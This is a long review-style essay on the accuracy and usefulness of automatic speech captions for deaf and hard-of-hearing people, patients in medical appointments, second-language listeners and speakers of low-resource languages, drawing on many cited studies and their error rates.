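Automatic captions make some of their largest errors when deaf people speak. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* cites a test in which Microsoft's software had an error rate of 18% for hearing speakers and 78% for deaf speakers. In the more recent *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no recognition errors for half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants but could not recognize two others' speech at all. One error rate therefore can't describe all deaf speakers. The result doesn't show that captions now work for half of them, because commands to a voice assistant are easier to recognize than conversation. In 2024, McDonnell's imaginary Alicia finds that captions help her with hearing classmates but not with new deaf friends.

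Automatic captions can have a high error rate for one group of speakers and still be no worse than the alternative. An unfamiliar accent can make lip reading harder, and seven of the ten CART captioners whom Wu and colleagues interviewed said that unclear, fast or accented speech lowered the quality of their captions. But the alternative needs to be tested with the same speakers, so a university whose seminars include many international students can't rely on a comparison that used only native speakers.

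### Who does the repair work

When captions fail, the deaf person usually has to work out what a garbled phrase meant, ask for a repeat or let it go. One Deaf woman in McDonnell and colleagues' study said hearing people did care but didn't necessarily think about deaf people, so she was typically the one who had to make a conversation work with captions.

Deaf people who speak also have to work to get software to recognise their speech. Wu and Jain (2026) report in *EvolveCaptions* that their participants slowed down, over-pronounced words, rehearsed or switched to typing. One said she became anxious in work meetings about whether she was speaking clearly enough.

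EvolveCaptions is designed to share this work between the deaf speaker and a hearing partner, and to make later captions more accurate. The hearing partner corrects the captions of the deaf person's speech as they appear. A language model then writes short sentences containing the words the software got wrong, the deaf person records them, and the system uses the recordings to adapt to that person's voice. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried it, each reading five scripts of about 600 words and making recordings after each of the first four.

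The median error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and the rate fell for all 12 people. On a 600-word script, that means about 200 errors instead of about 300. The speaker typically made over 40 recordings, totaling four and a half minutes of speech, and the hearing partner corrected or flagged captions about 72 times. The software learned from the partner's work, so it helped with later captions too.

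Captions with a third of the words wrong are still very hard to use. Wu and Jain chose a small model that could adapt in under a minute, so a larger one might start from a much lower error rate. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over from reading scripts aloud to talking freely.

Participants said they would make the effort for work meetings, especially technical ones, but were less willing to for casual conversation. An employer could also book a captioner most easily for work meetings. Over lunch or in a corridor, there is usually no captioner and nobody correcting the text, so a deaf speaker whose speech the software does not recognise may still have to type.

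## Medical appointments, where a wrong caption can do harm

A clinic usually knows in advance that a patient is coming, so it could book a captioner more easily than friends meeting for lunch could. But clinics seldom book one for patients with hearing loss who speak rather than sign. These patients rely on hearing aids, lip reading and asking the doctor to repeat things, and they can easily leave with the wrong idea about a drug or an operation. Captions could prevent some of these misunderstandings, but errors in the captions could also cause new ones.

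### What patients have without captions

*Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* (Hughes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that US clinics generally have a system for providing sign language interpreters but probably none for helping patients with hearing loss who speak rather than sign. Both groups have a legal right to effective communication. The Hearing Loss Association of America's *Effective Communication in Healthcare* tells patients they can request captioning, a listening device, a clear mask or an interpreter.

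Even signers cannot count on getting an interpreter. *Reframing Our Health Care System for Patients With Hearing Loss* (McKee, James and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 37% of Deaf people in Florida said a health care facility had denied them an interpreter in the previous year. For *Access to Orthopedic Care for Deaf Patients With Distal Radius Fractures*, researchers posed as patients with broken wrists. About 82% of offices offered an interpreter or asked whether the patient needed one. The share was 95.5% at academic hospitals and 68.2% at community hospitals.

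Patients with hearing loss who communicate by speaking usually have to manage on their own. In *Emergency department patient‐centred care perspectives from deaf and hard‐of‐hearing patients*, patients described asking staff to remove their masks, face them and repeat things. Some gave up after several requests because they felt unable to press a doctor. Of the 46 cancer patients with hearing loss in *I do not hear you!*, only 16 had no problem telling their doctor that they had not fully understood. Thirty-six had at least slight difficulty identifying the decisive facts when a doctor asked for their consent to treatment.

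Doctors may not notice when communication with a patient fails. McKee and colleagues cite a study in which 87% of health care providers thought they communicated effectively with deaf signers, even without interpreters. US doctors interviewed for *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* described using pen and paper or a whiteboard, or getting the information they needed from the patient's caregiver.

Opaque masks make lip reading impossible. In *How Does a Face Mask Impact Speech Perception?*, listeners recognised more speech when they could see an unmasked speaker, but seeing a masked speaker did not help significantly. The tests in *Comparison of Prototype Transparent Mask, Opaque Mask, and No Mask* suggest that a transparent mask can restore some of this benefit, so a clinic should consider one whether or not it provides captions.

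In 2020, people who had suddenly gone deaf were using speech recognition apps during appointments at one hospital clinic, according to *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps for the Hearing Impaired*. For these patients, the realistic alternative to a clinic's captioning system is the app on their own phone.

### The Michigan pilot

Hughes and colleagues tested automatic captions in a patient room at a University of Michigan family medicine clinic. Two of the researchers, Liang-Yuan Wu and Dhruv Jain, also built EvolveCaptions. Eleven deaf and hard-of-hearing adults who preferred to speak English took part, but one person's data was lost when equipment failed. The other ten were aged 20 to 66, and all wore hearing aids or cochlear implants. Seven described their hearing loss as severe or profound.

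Each participant had three scripted consultations, about back pain, a headache and high blood pressure. A medical student in a surgical mask played the doctor. Google's speech recognition produced the captions, which appeared on two iPads on the table between them, one facing each person. Participants rated the captions after each consultation. One rating went missing, which left 29.

| Participants' rating | Consultations |
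|---|---|
| Captions were not distracting | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Captions were easy to watch while talking | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Trusted the captions' accuracy, completely or somewhat | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Satisfied with the captions, very or somewhat | 22 of 29 (76%) |

The researchers also compared the captions of the doctors' speech with professional CART transcripts. They report word error rates between 12.7% and 22.8%, though their detailed results include one consultation at 12.2%. The average was about 14%, or one word in seven. Accuracy depended partly on which student played the doctor. Error rates were 12.7–13.7% for the five participants who saw one student and 14.4–16.7% for the five who saw the other.

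A 61-year-old woman with severe hearing loss told the researchers, "I felt confident nothing important was missed." The error rate across her three consultations was 13.1%. A 66-year-old woman said the system "just worked" and that she had stopped thinking about it after a few lines. Her consultations had an error rate of 16.7%, the highest of all ten participants, and the rate reached 22.8% in the one about back pain.

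Their trust may have been justified. Many of the errors may have been harmless, such as a missing "um" or "the", and any mistakes in the professional transcripts would have counted against the software. But Hughes and colleagues noted that the software tended to get medical terms wrong. Neither woman could have known whether her captions contained a serious error, and the researchers did not sort the errors by how serious they were.

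The pilot had no consultations without captions, so it cannot show how much the captions helped. No one tested what participants had understood. The scripts covered common complaints, and one participant wondered how the system would handle more complex medical terms. The team that developed the system also read the interview questions aloud, which may have encouraged polite answers. The masks prevented lip reading, so the participants had more to gain from captions than patients whose doctors show their faces.

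The ratings show that captions can be used in a consultation without getting in the way, and several participants said they felt calmer. One called the captions "leaps better" than trying to follow a masked doctor without them. This compares captions with the realistic alternative, but it is one person's impression.

*Real-Time Captioning for Improving Informed Consent* (Spehar, Tye-Murray and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence that captions help patients. Older adults with hearing aids took part in simulated discussions about regional anaesthesia, with and without real-time captions. They remembered few details either way, but they recalled significantly more of the key points with captions, although better recall does not rule out false beliefs.

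### Why readers miss fluent errors

A reader can catch a caption error by comparing the text with the sound or by noticing that the text makes no sense. Someone who cannot hear the doctor has only the second method, and it fails when the wrong words form a sensible sentence. Speech recognition often produces such sentences. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, give examples from simulated consultations with added noise:

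| What the patient said | What the software wrote |
|---|---|
| Breathless after 3 or 4 flights of stairs | Breathless after three or four steps |
| Intense pain for the last two hours | Intense pain for the last two days |
| Does not see a larger circular rash | Sees a larger circular rash |

Here the patient was speaking, but doctors' instructions are also full of numbers, time periods and negatives.

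Jiang and colleagues ran the Whisper large-v3 model on 272 simulated consultations. Without added noise, its word error rate was 16.5%, close to the Michigan average. In 19% of these consultations, the transcript changed at least one medically relevant item from present to absent or the reverse, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". With other people talking in the background, this rose to at least 35%. Captions could therefore mislead much more often in a busy clinic than in a quiet room.

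Word error rate is a poor indicator of this danger. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model write medical notes from the transcripts. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes rated unsafe. A patient may interpret captions differently from the way a language model interprets transcripts, so the figures for notes do not apply directly to captions.

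For *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians judged whether errors in 298 transcribed remarks by patients would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most would not have, but word error rate did little to distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes counting only errors in terms from a list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This measure would give proper weight to a swapped drug, but it would not count a missing "not".

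Caption errors may do the most harm to the people who most need captions. *The Effects of Captioning Errors, Background Noise, and Hearing Loss on Memory* (Crandell, Silcox and colleagues, 2022) found that even one wrong word in a caption made people remember speech less well, and that the effect was largest among older adults with poorer hearing. But the study compared faulty captions with perfect ones, so these people may still remember more with faulty captions than with none.

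### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition software can also add whole phrases or sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. About 1.4% of the recordings produced invented text, and 38% of those transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or a made-up name or health condition.

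The recordings averaged ten seconds, so at that rate 15 minutes of speech would contain one or two invented passages. These were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), probably because aphasia causes longer pauses and the software sometimes filled silence with words. Medical appointments also have long silences, for example while a doctor types or listens to a patient's chest.

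When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused Whisper to invent text still did. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented nothing comparable on those recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the 187 recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other services could still have failed on different recordings.

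Later tests show that the problem is wider. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check how seven leading systems transcribed recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so these rates are much higher than a patient should expect. Some of the invented text appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct.

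Most of the invented phrases were short and familiar, such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes". Barański and colleagues used a language model to rate their severity, and it classed many as minor. But in a consultation, an invented "yes" could be dangerous if it appeared just after a patient asked whether to keep taking a drug.

Speech recognition systems still sometimes produce text when nobody is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four recent systems did so for 25% to 36% of clips that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for a system trained to recognise when to write nothing. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, cut Whisper large-v3's rate of such errors on audio without speech from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. Developers can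 reduce the problem considerably, but a clinic cannot assume the product it buys includes such a fix.

Newer systems built on language models do better with clear sound. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two of them rarely invented text on one set of recordings but did so on up to 20% of clips from noisier phone calls. None of these tests used live captions in real appointments, so we don't know how often patients would see invented text there.

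### Safeguards

Software could mark the words it is unsure of. Shiver's viewers liked the idea of colouring likely errors, though most did not find the version they saw helpful. Finding the errors is the larger problem. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper's output caught 58.5% of the clips with invented text, and only 53.9% of its warnings were correct. Language models asked to look for invented text also missed much of it, according to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026). Marking might still help with garbled names, but patients could assume that unmarked sentences are right.

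The doctor is better placed to catch errors, having heard what was actually said. The second screen in the Michigan pilot makes this possible, but a doctor who is talking and watching the patient will not read every line. Checking the screen after naming a drug, a dose or a date makes more sense.

A stronger check is "teach-back", which McKee and colleagues recommend. The doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they need to do. If a patient says "I take two tablets a day" when the doctor said one, the doctor can notice the mistake, whether it came from a caption, lip reading or memory. This does not depend on patients admitting they are confused, which many of the cancer patients found hard. But it takes time and only covers the points the doctor asks about. If the doctor cannot easily understand the patient's speech, the patient can write or type the answer.

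A written summary gives patients something to check after they get home. In RNID's *Healthcare Survey Research Note Scotland* (2025), only 56% of deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents said they left appointments with a clear understanding of the outcome and next steps. The clinician should write the summary or check it against what they meant to say, because a summary made from the captions can repeat their errors. Even without added noise, 13.6% of the automatic notes in Jiang and colleagues' test were unsafe. Their system could remove claims the transcript didn't support, but an invented drug in the transcript would appear to be supported. Patients who read little English may need the summary in sign language.

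Clinics should offer a professional captioner or interpreter for planned consent discussions and for appointments where a doctor expects to give a serious diagnosis. A captioner may cost $220 for a short appointment, but that is a small fraction of the price of most operations. McKee and colleagues argue that clinics should treat such costs as a normal business expense. People make mistakes too, but a captioner who cannot make out a word may at least leave a visible gap. Some patients will prefer software for privacy, and they should be free to choose it once they know its limits.

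A hospital can make consent safer without captions. *'Leave no one behind'* describes a humanitarian mission on which surgeons who fitted cochlear implants used plain-language sheets, a whiteboard and interpreters. Where possible, a local anaesthetist from outside the team also made sure patients understood that they could refuse. A clinic with more money could take at least the same precautions.

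Emergencies are harder, because treatment may have to start before a captioner can join. Staff could reasonably use automatic captions at once, ask the patient to repeat back anything about drugs, allergies or consent, and bring in a remote captioner or interpreter as soon as possible.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether captions reduce misunderstandings by randomly assigning patients with hearing loss to appointments with or without automatic captions. Both groups should keep their hearing aids, companions and written notes, and any masks their doctors need should be clear. A third group should have professional captioners.

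Right after the appointment, an interviewer who does not know which group the patient was in would ask about each important point, such as the name of a drug, when to take it and what to do if it causes problems. Patients would also say how sure they were of their answers. The researchers would compare the answers with a recording and count correct answers, gaps and confident mistakes separately, because the break-even calculation for harm depends on the number of each. A clinician would correct any mistakes before the patient went home.

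Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose patients misunderstand 10% of instructions without captions and 7% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of instructions needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

With ten instructions per appointment, that means at least 135 patients in each group. The number needed would be higher, because a patient who misunderstands one instruction is more likely to misunderstand another.

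Researchers could also run a smaller experiment with actors playing the doctors. They would deliberately put a few plausible-sounding errors into the captions, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", and count how many the participants noticed. This would directly measure whether people's trust falls when the captions are wrong, which the Michigan pilot could not do.

The University of California, San Francisco, is enrolling about 50 adults with hearing loss in a pilot of automatic captions, according to the UCSF Otolaryngology Innovation Center's *PRISM*. Participants will use the captions on a tablet, glasses or another display during routine visits. The researchers plan to study whether the captions improve comprehension, but they don't mention a comparison group without captions, and 50 patients would be too few to detect a drop in misunderstandings from 10% to 7%.

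## Following speech in a second language

Patients with hearing loss have a legal right to effective communication, even though few clinics book a captioner for them. People who hear well but are listening in a second language rarely have such a right, and almost none of them have had a captioner. For them, the realistic alternative to automatic captions is therefore nearly always no captions. In online teaching, for example, Malakul and Park (2023) note in *The effects of using an auto-subtitle system in educational videos* that nobody requires lesson producers to add subtitles in other languages.

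Second-language listeners lose less than deaf viewers do when there are no captions, because they can still hear the speech. A deaf student may get almost nothing from an uncaptioned lecture, so even poor captions could be better than none. A student from abroad may already follow most of the lecture, and the same captions could be worse than none if they draw attention away from the lecturer's voice. Second-language listeners can also check the captions against what they hear, if they know the language well enough to notice a mismatch.

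Captions in the language of the speech differ from translated subtitles. To translate a talk, software usually transcribes the speech first and then machine-translates the text, which can add errors. A viewer who does not know the original language cannot check the subtitles by ear.

### How many errors are too many

*Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers’ Comprehension* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues at IBM, 2009) tested how accurate automatic transcripts had to be to help. The participants were Chinese university students who had passed a national English test but could not necessarily follow spoken conversation. Each student watched six English clips of about three and a half minutes with the sound on, and answered five questions after each: two clips had no transcript, two had a perfect one and two had an automatic one. Unlike Shiver, Pan and colleagues rotated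 the clips across the three conditions.

| Words wrong in the automatic transcript | Students | Understanding compared with no transcript | Understanding compared with a perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| 20% | 24 | Better, but possibly by chance (p = 0.078) | Significantly worse |
| 35% | 6 | Worse | – |

Pan and colleagues concluded that the error rate must be below 20%, but their evidence for that exact limit is weak. The result at 35% comes from a pilot with six people, half of whom said the transcript was distracting enough to get in the way. At 20%, the students did better with a transcript than without one. Even if the true benefit was as large as observed, an experiment with 24 people would miss statistical significance more than half the time.

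Different students took part at the 10% and 20% error rates, so the two results are hard to compare. The 10% group found the clips without transcripts harder than the 20% group did (3.52 on a five-point scale, against 2.92), so they may have had more to gain. The experiments are good evidence that a transcript with one word in ten wrong helps listeners like these, but they only suggest the error rate at which transcripts stop helping.

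Similarly, the transcripts made students more confident in their answers when 10% of the words were wrong, but not when 20% were. At 20%, the transcripts also seemed to help more with the general argument than with details such as numbers and names, though that difference could be due to chance.

Automatic text also arrives late. *Effects of Automated Transcription Delay on Non-native Speakers’ Comprehension* compared no transcript with two transcripts that ran two seconds behind the speech, one perfect and one with 10% of words wrong. The delayed text still improved understanding, but the delay made the experience worse. Hard-of-hearing television viewers disliked late captions too.

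In 2009 IBM's system reached an error rate of 10% only after engineers had adapted it to the topic of the clips. The best systems now average about 5% on short English recordings, so a lecturer with a good microphone may well get captions that would have counted as excellent then. A noisy room or a lecturer who is also speaking a second language can still raise the error rate.

People also differ in how they use the text. Cao, Yamashita and Ishida (2018), in *Effects of Automated Transcripts on Non-Native Speakers' Listening Comprehension*, had 20 non-native listeners press a button whenever they failed to understand something, once with sound alone and once with an automatic transcript as well. They then tested two transcript displays with 22 listeners. The more people concentrated on the sound, the more they tended to prefer text designed to appear quickly. They found that a display that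 did not suit a person's way of listening harmed comprehension. Any single default will therefore be wrong for some listeners, and letting them choose would be an easy improvement.

### A semester of live transcripts

Researchers cannot learn from short clips whether captions help over a whole course. In *The role of live transcripts in synchronous online L2 classrooms*, Wang and Chen (2023) followed 129 Japanese science and engineering students through a 15-week academic reading course, taught in English on Zoom by one teacher. The students were in four classes, two with weaker English and two with stronger English. The teacher turned on Zoom's automatic transcripts for one class at each level, and about 95% of the words were correct. The other two classes, the comparison groups, had no transcripts but still had the teacher's voice and the textbook on the screen.

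| Class | Live transcripts | Average grade, out of 80 | Average share of students completing an in-class activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker English | No | 55.5 | 70.4% |
| Weaker English | Yes | 55.2 | 95.0% |
| Stronger English | No | 60.0 | 86.9% |
| Stronger English | Yes | 59.7 | 89.4% |

The transcripts made no difference to grades. This is not very surprising, because the grades came from reading tests, written summaries, reading reports and a final exam, and a student could do well in most of these without catching every word of the lectures. Wang and Chen also suggest that students got used to the teacher's speech and needed less help over the weeks. They cite a study by Rodgers and Webb in which 372 Japanese students watched ten episodes of an American television programme with or without captions. The captions significantly improved comprehension in only three episodes.

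The difference in participation among weaker students is large, and it makes sense that people join in more when they understand the instructions. Several students said they had looked at the transcript to find out what to do. But there was only one class of each kind, so the gap could reflect something else about those classes. Students needed to complete two-thirds of the activities to get credit, and the weaker class without transcripts averaged just over that. Its members may have agreed that the minimum was enough. Wang and Chen regretted not asking them why they skipped activities.

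Four students found it hard to watch, listen and read at once. Three others, all in the stronger class, worried that relying on the text would weaken their listening. Whether weaker listening matters depends on what a student is trying to learn. Captions that make listening unnecessary do no harm in a physics lecture, where the student needs to understand the physics. But a language student will one day have to manage without captions, so a fair test would check how well students follow speech after the captions are gone, which the Japanese study did not do.

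Captions could also teach mistakes. One student used the transcripts to check spelling, but the software often got Japanese names and specialist terms wrong. None of these studies tested whether students remembered the wrong versions. In an experiment by Pucci, in *Multi-modality For All*, errors did not stop students from understanding a lecture in English but did make them see the captions as unreliable. Only 16 people took part, divided among four caption designs. The experiment can't show whether they would have understood more or less without captions, because it didn't test a lecture without them.

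Even captions with no particular problems do not help every listener. *Listen or Read?* describes an experiment in which 131 French-speaking students watched an academic video in English with English captions, French subtitles or neither. The students' level of English affected how much they understood, but the captions and subtitles did not. The article also reports that weaker learners mostly read captions, while stronger ones move between text, sound and picture. Weaker learners may therefore gain more from good captions and lose more from bad ones, because they depend on the text and are less able to hear when it is wrong.

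### Automatic translation

Malakul and Park tested translated subtitles on 79 Thai secondary school pupils, who watched two short English animations about artificial intelligence. One class had Thai subtitles that YouTube's software produced by recognising the English speech and translating it. Another had subtitles by Thai translators, and a third had none. On ten multiple-choice questions, pupils averaged 5.7 with automatic subtitles, 4.6 with human ones and 4.1 with none. When the scores were adjusted for the pupils' English, the automatic subtitles were still significantly better than none and did not differ significantly from the human ones.

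The class with automatic subtitles may have been better at this kind of test, which is more likely than software teaching pupils more than competent translators did. If differences between classes can produce a 1.1-point gap in the software's favour, they could also account for much of the 1.6-point gap between automatic subtitles and none. The result is encouraging for pupils who would otherwise have had only the English, but a trial that assigned individual pupils to each version would be much more convincing.

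At an international conference, the realistic alternative to automatic captions may be a human interpreter. Li, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous interpreting with auto-subtitling*, showed a United Nations speech in Arabic to 45 Mandarin speakers who knew no Arabic. Fifteen read automatic Chinese subtitles, fifteen listened to a Chinese interpreter and fifteen had both. The groups scored 70, 74 and 75 out of 100, respectively, on a test of the content, and the differences were not significant.

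The software made its subtitles by transcribing the interpreter's Chinese, so a person had done all the translating, and the study did not compare machine translation with an interpreter. The groups were also small. By a standard calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points in favor of reading the subtitles to 19 points in favor of listening to the interpreter.

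The most useful result comes from Li and colleagues, who recorded brain activity through a headset. People who only read showed signs of the most stress, people who only listened showed signs of the most mental effort, and people who did both showed the least of either. Such recordings measure stress and effort only indirectly, but the result gives organisers a reason to add subtitles to interpreting rather than replace it. Earlier studies described in *Watching subtitled videos with the sound off affects viewers’ comprehension* similarly found that people who watched subtitled video without sound reported working harder, although they understood about as much.

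Automatic captions for professionally subtitled television should be compared with the subtitles viewers already have. In *Through the Eyes of the Viewer*, Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz (2025) tracked the eyes of 82 Arabic speakers during a ten-minute episode of a BBC comedy drama. Half had Amazon's professional Arabic subtitles and half had subtitles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. The GPT-4o group spent 81.5% more time reading subtitles. The difference was largest among viewers with advanced English, probably because they could hear where the Arabic did not match the dialogue. Being able to check a translation by ear is useful, but it takes attention away from the programme.

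The episode was a hard test because 43% of its dialogue contained idioms, wordplay, emotional nuance or cultural references. Abu-Rayyash and Lacruz measured where people looked, not what they understood, and nobody watched without subtitles. Their results are a good reason for a streaming service to keep its translators, but they provide little evidence about a home video that no translator would ever have worked on.

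### Disabled people who use several languages

Some people need captions both because of a disability and because the speech is in their second language. For *Toward Language Justice*, Desai, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 such people in the United States and Canada, nine of whom also kept diaries. Some were deaf or hard of hearing. Others were neurodivergent or had other disabilities, and used captions to pick out a voice from background noise or to remember what someone had just asked.

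Some of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants could get a professional captioner at work or university, but people with other disabilities could not because, as one of them put it, "they want you to have a [specific] diagnosis". Their realistic alternative to automatic captions was no captions, even where their institution paid captioners for other people. However, the institution had set the rule about who qualified and could change it.

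Automatic captions failed badly when speakers changed language, as multilingual families and colleagues often do. The software kept transcribing the speech as if it were still in the first language, and one participant said the captions became "completely gibberish". Another had to change the language in a phone app by hand during conversations. At the time of the study, Zoom offered automatic captions in 35 languages but only one at a time.

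Human captioners often served these viewers poorly too. In films, they would note only that a character was speaking Spanish. One man who watched Portuguese programmes with English captions found that the captions disappeared whenever somebody spoke English, because the captioners assumed that anyone who could read English could also hear it. Current professional captions are therefore a low benchmark for multilingual speech. Desai and colleagues recommend naming the language in brackets and letting viewers display captions in two languages at once, which would improve both human and automatic captions.

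Word error rate can mislead here as well. Cantonese captions usually follow standard written Chinese, which differs from what people say aloud, so a good caption could score badly against a transcript of the speech. Some participants understood a family language they could not read easily. One followed Hindi films by reading the English subtitles and translating them back into Hindi in her head to match the sound. Accurate captions in Hindi script might have been less useful to her than mediocre ones in English.

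### Languages with few or no captioners

The world has more than 7,000 languages. For most of them, professional captioners are probably unavailable, and until recently there was no software either. In November 2025 Meta released a family of free models that recognise over 1,600 languages, more than 500 of which no earlier system had covered. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report that the largest model got an average of 3.1% of characters wrong in the 249 languages with over 50 hours of transcribed training speech, and 18.0% in 546 languages with under 10 hours. Only 195 of those 546 had an error rate below 10%.

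These figures make captions look more accurate than they would be to read, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports that the top-ranked system for this West African language got 13.6% of characters wrong, but 47.5% of words.

An independent test of everyday speech gave much higher error rates. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. It tested Meta's largest model as released, and a smaller model from the same family after further training on recordings in each language. The table gives word error rates for some of the languages and the average for all 19.

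| Language | Largest model, as released | Smaller model, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 11.7% |
| Shona | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Akan | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 37.0% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Average of all 19 | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Speech read aloud is much easier to recognise than spontaneous speech. In Lingala, the released model got 12.1% of words wrong when people read sentences and 35.3% when they described pictures. OpenAI's older Whisper software supports four of the 19 languages, and its error rates on them ranged from 78% to 117% (the rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors). A company's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to whether the captions are readable.

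The problem also affects larger languages. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) found error rates mostly between 25% and 30% on videos in seven languages, including Hebrew and Japanese. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that leading systems that did well on standard tests still struggled with YouTube speech from seven Arabic-speaking countries and in major Asian languages such as Vietnamese and Indonesian.

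Whether such captions are better than nothing depends on who is reading. Text with 61% of the words wrong would almost certainly distract a hearing person who half understands Tigrinya, since the students in the IBM pilot did worse with captions that had 35% of the words wrong. A deaf Tigrinya speaker has less to lose but may not gain anything. In the webcast experiment by Munteanu and colleagues, a transcript with 45% of the words wrong was no better than no transcript, and Meta's released model had a higher error rate than that in 12 of the 19 languages.

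That limit comes from English, and it may be too strict for languages that express a lot in long words. A reader can often recognise a long word with one wrong letter, even though the word counts as a full error. So a Bambara caption with nearly half its words "wrong" might be more readable than an English one with the same score. Nobody seems to have tested this with deaf readers or learners in any of these languages.

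*LoASR-Bench* (2026) tested models on 25 languages and found that they often wrote in the wrong script or mistook one language for another. Readers can spot these errors at once and turn the captions off. Fluent errors are harder to notice, and they could become more common as the software improves.

Even perfect captions would not reach everybody. Keren and colleagues point out that many of these languages are mainly spoken and have few standard spellings, so some speakers will find captions hard to read. Rough transcripts may help those communities more in other ways, such as by making recordings of folk tales searchable. A search can work when only some of the words are right, which is too few for someone reading captions.

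Where general software does not work, the best available alternative may be software trained on more of the language. For Wolaytta, further training cut the error rate from 85% to 37%. But the recordings for the African test totalled about 2,300 hours, an average of 120 per language, and people had to transcribe them. Communities can start with much less. When Keren and colleagues gave a version of their model ten transcribed examples in a language it had not been trained on, it got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for a standard model without examples. That is close to the best Bambara system but still well short of good captions.

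On one processor thread, the most accurate of the retrained models took four to five seconds to process each second of speech, which is too slow for live captions on a cheap device. Olufemi and colleagues found that a simpler model ran four times faster than speech, but with an average error rate of 35.0%. For a recording, a village school could run the slower model overnight and ask a fluent speaker to correct the result. This wouldn't require a professional captioner, and it would probably help a deaf pupil more than live captions with a third of the words wrong.
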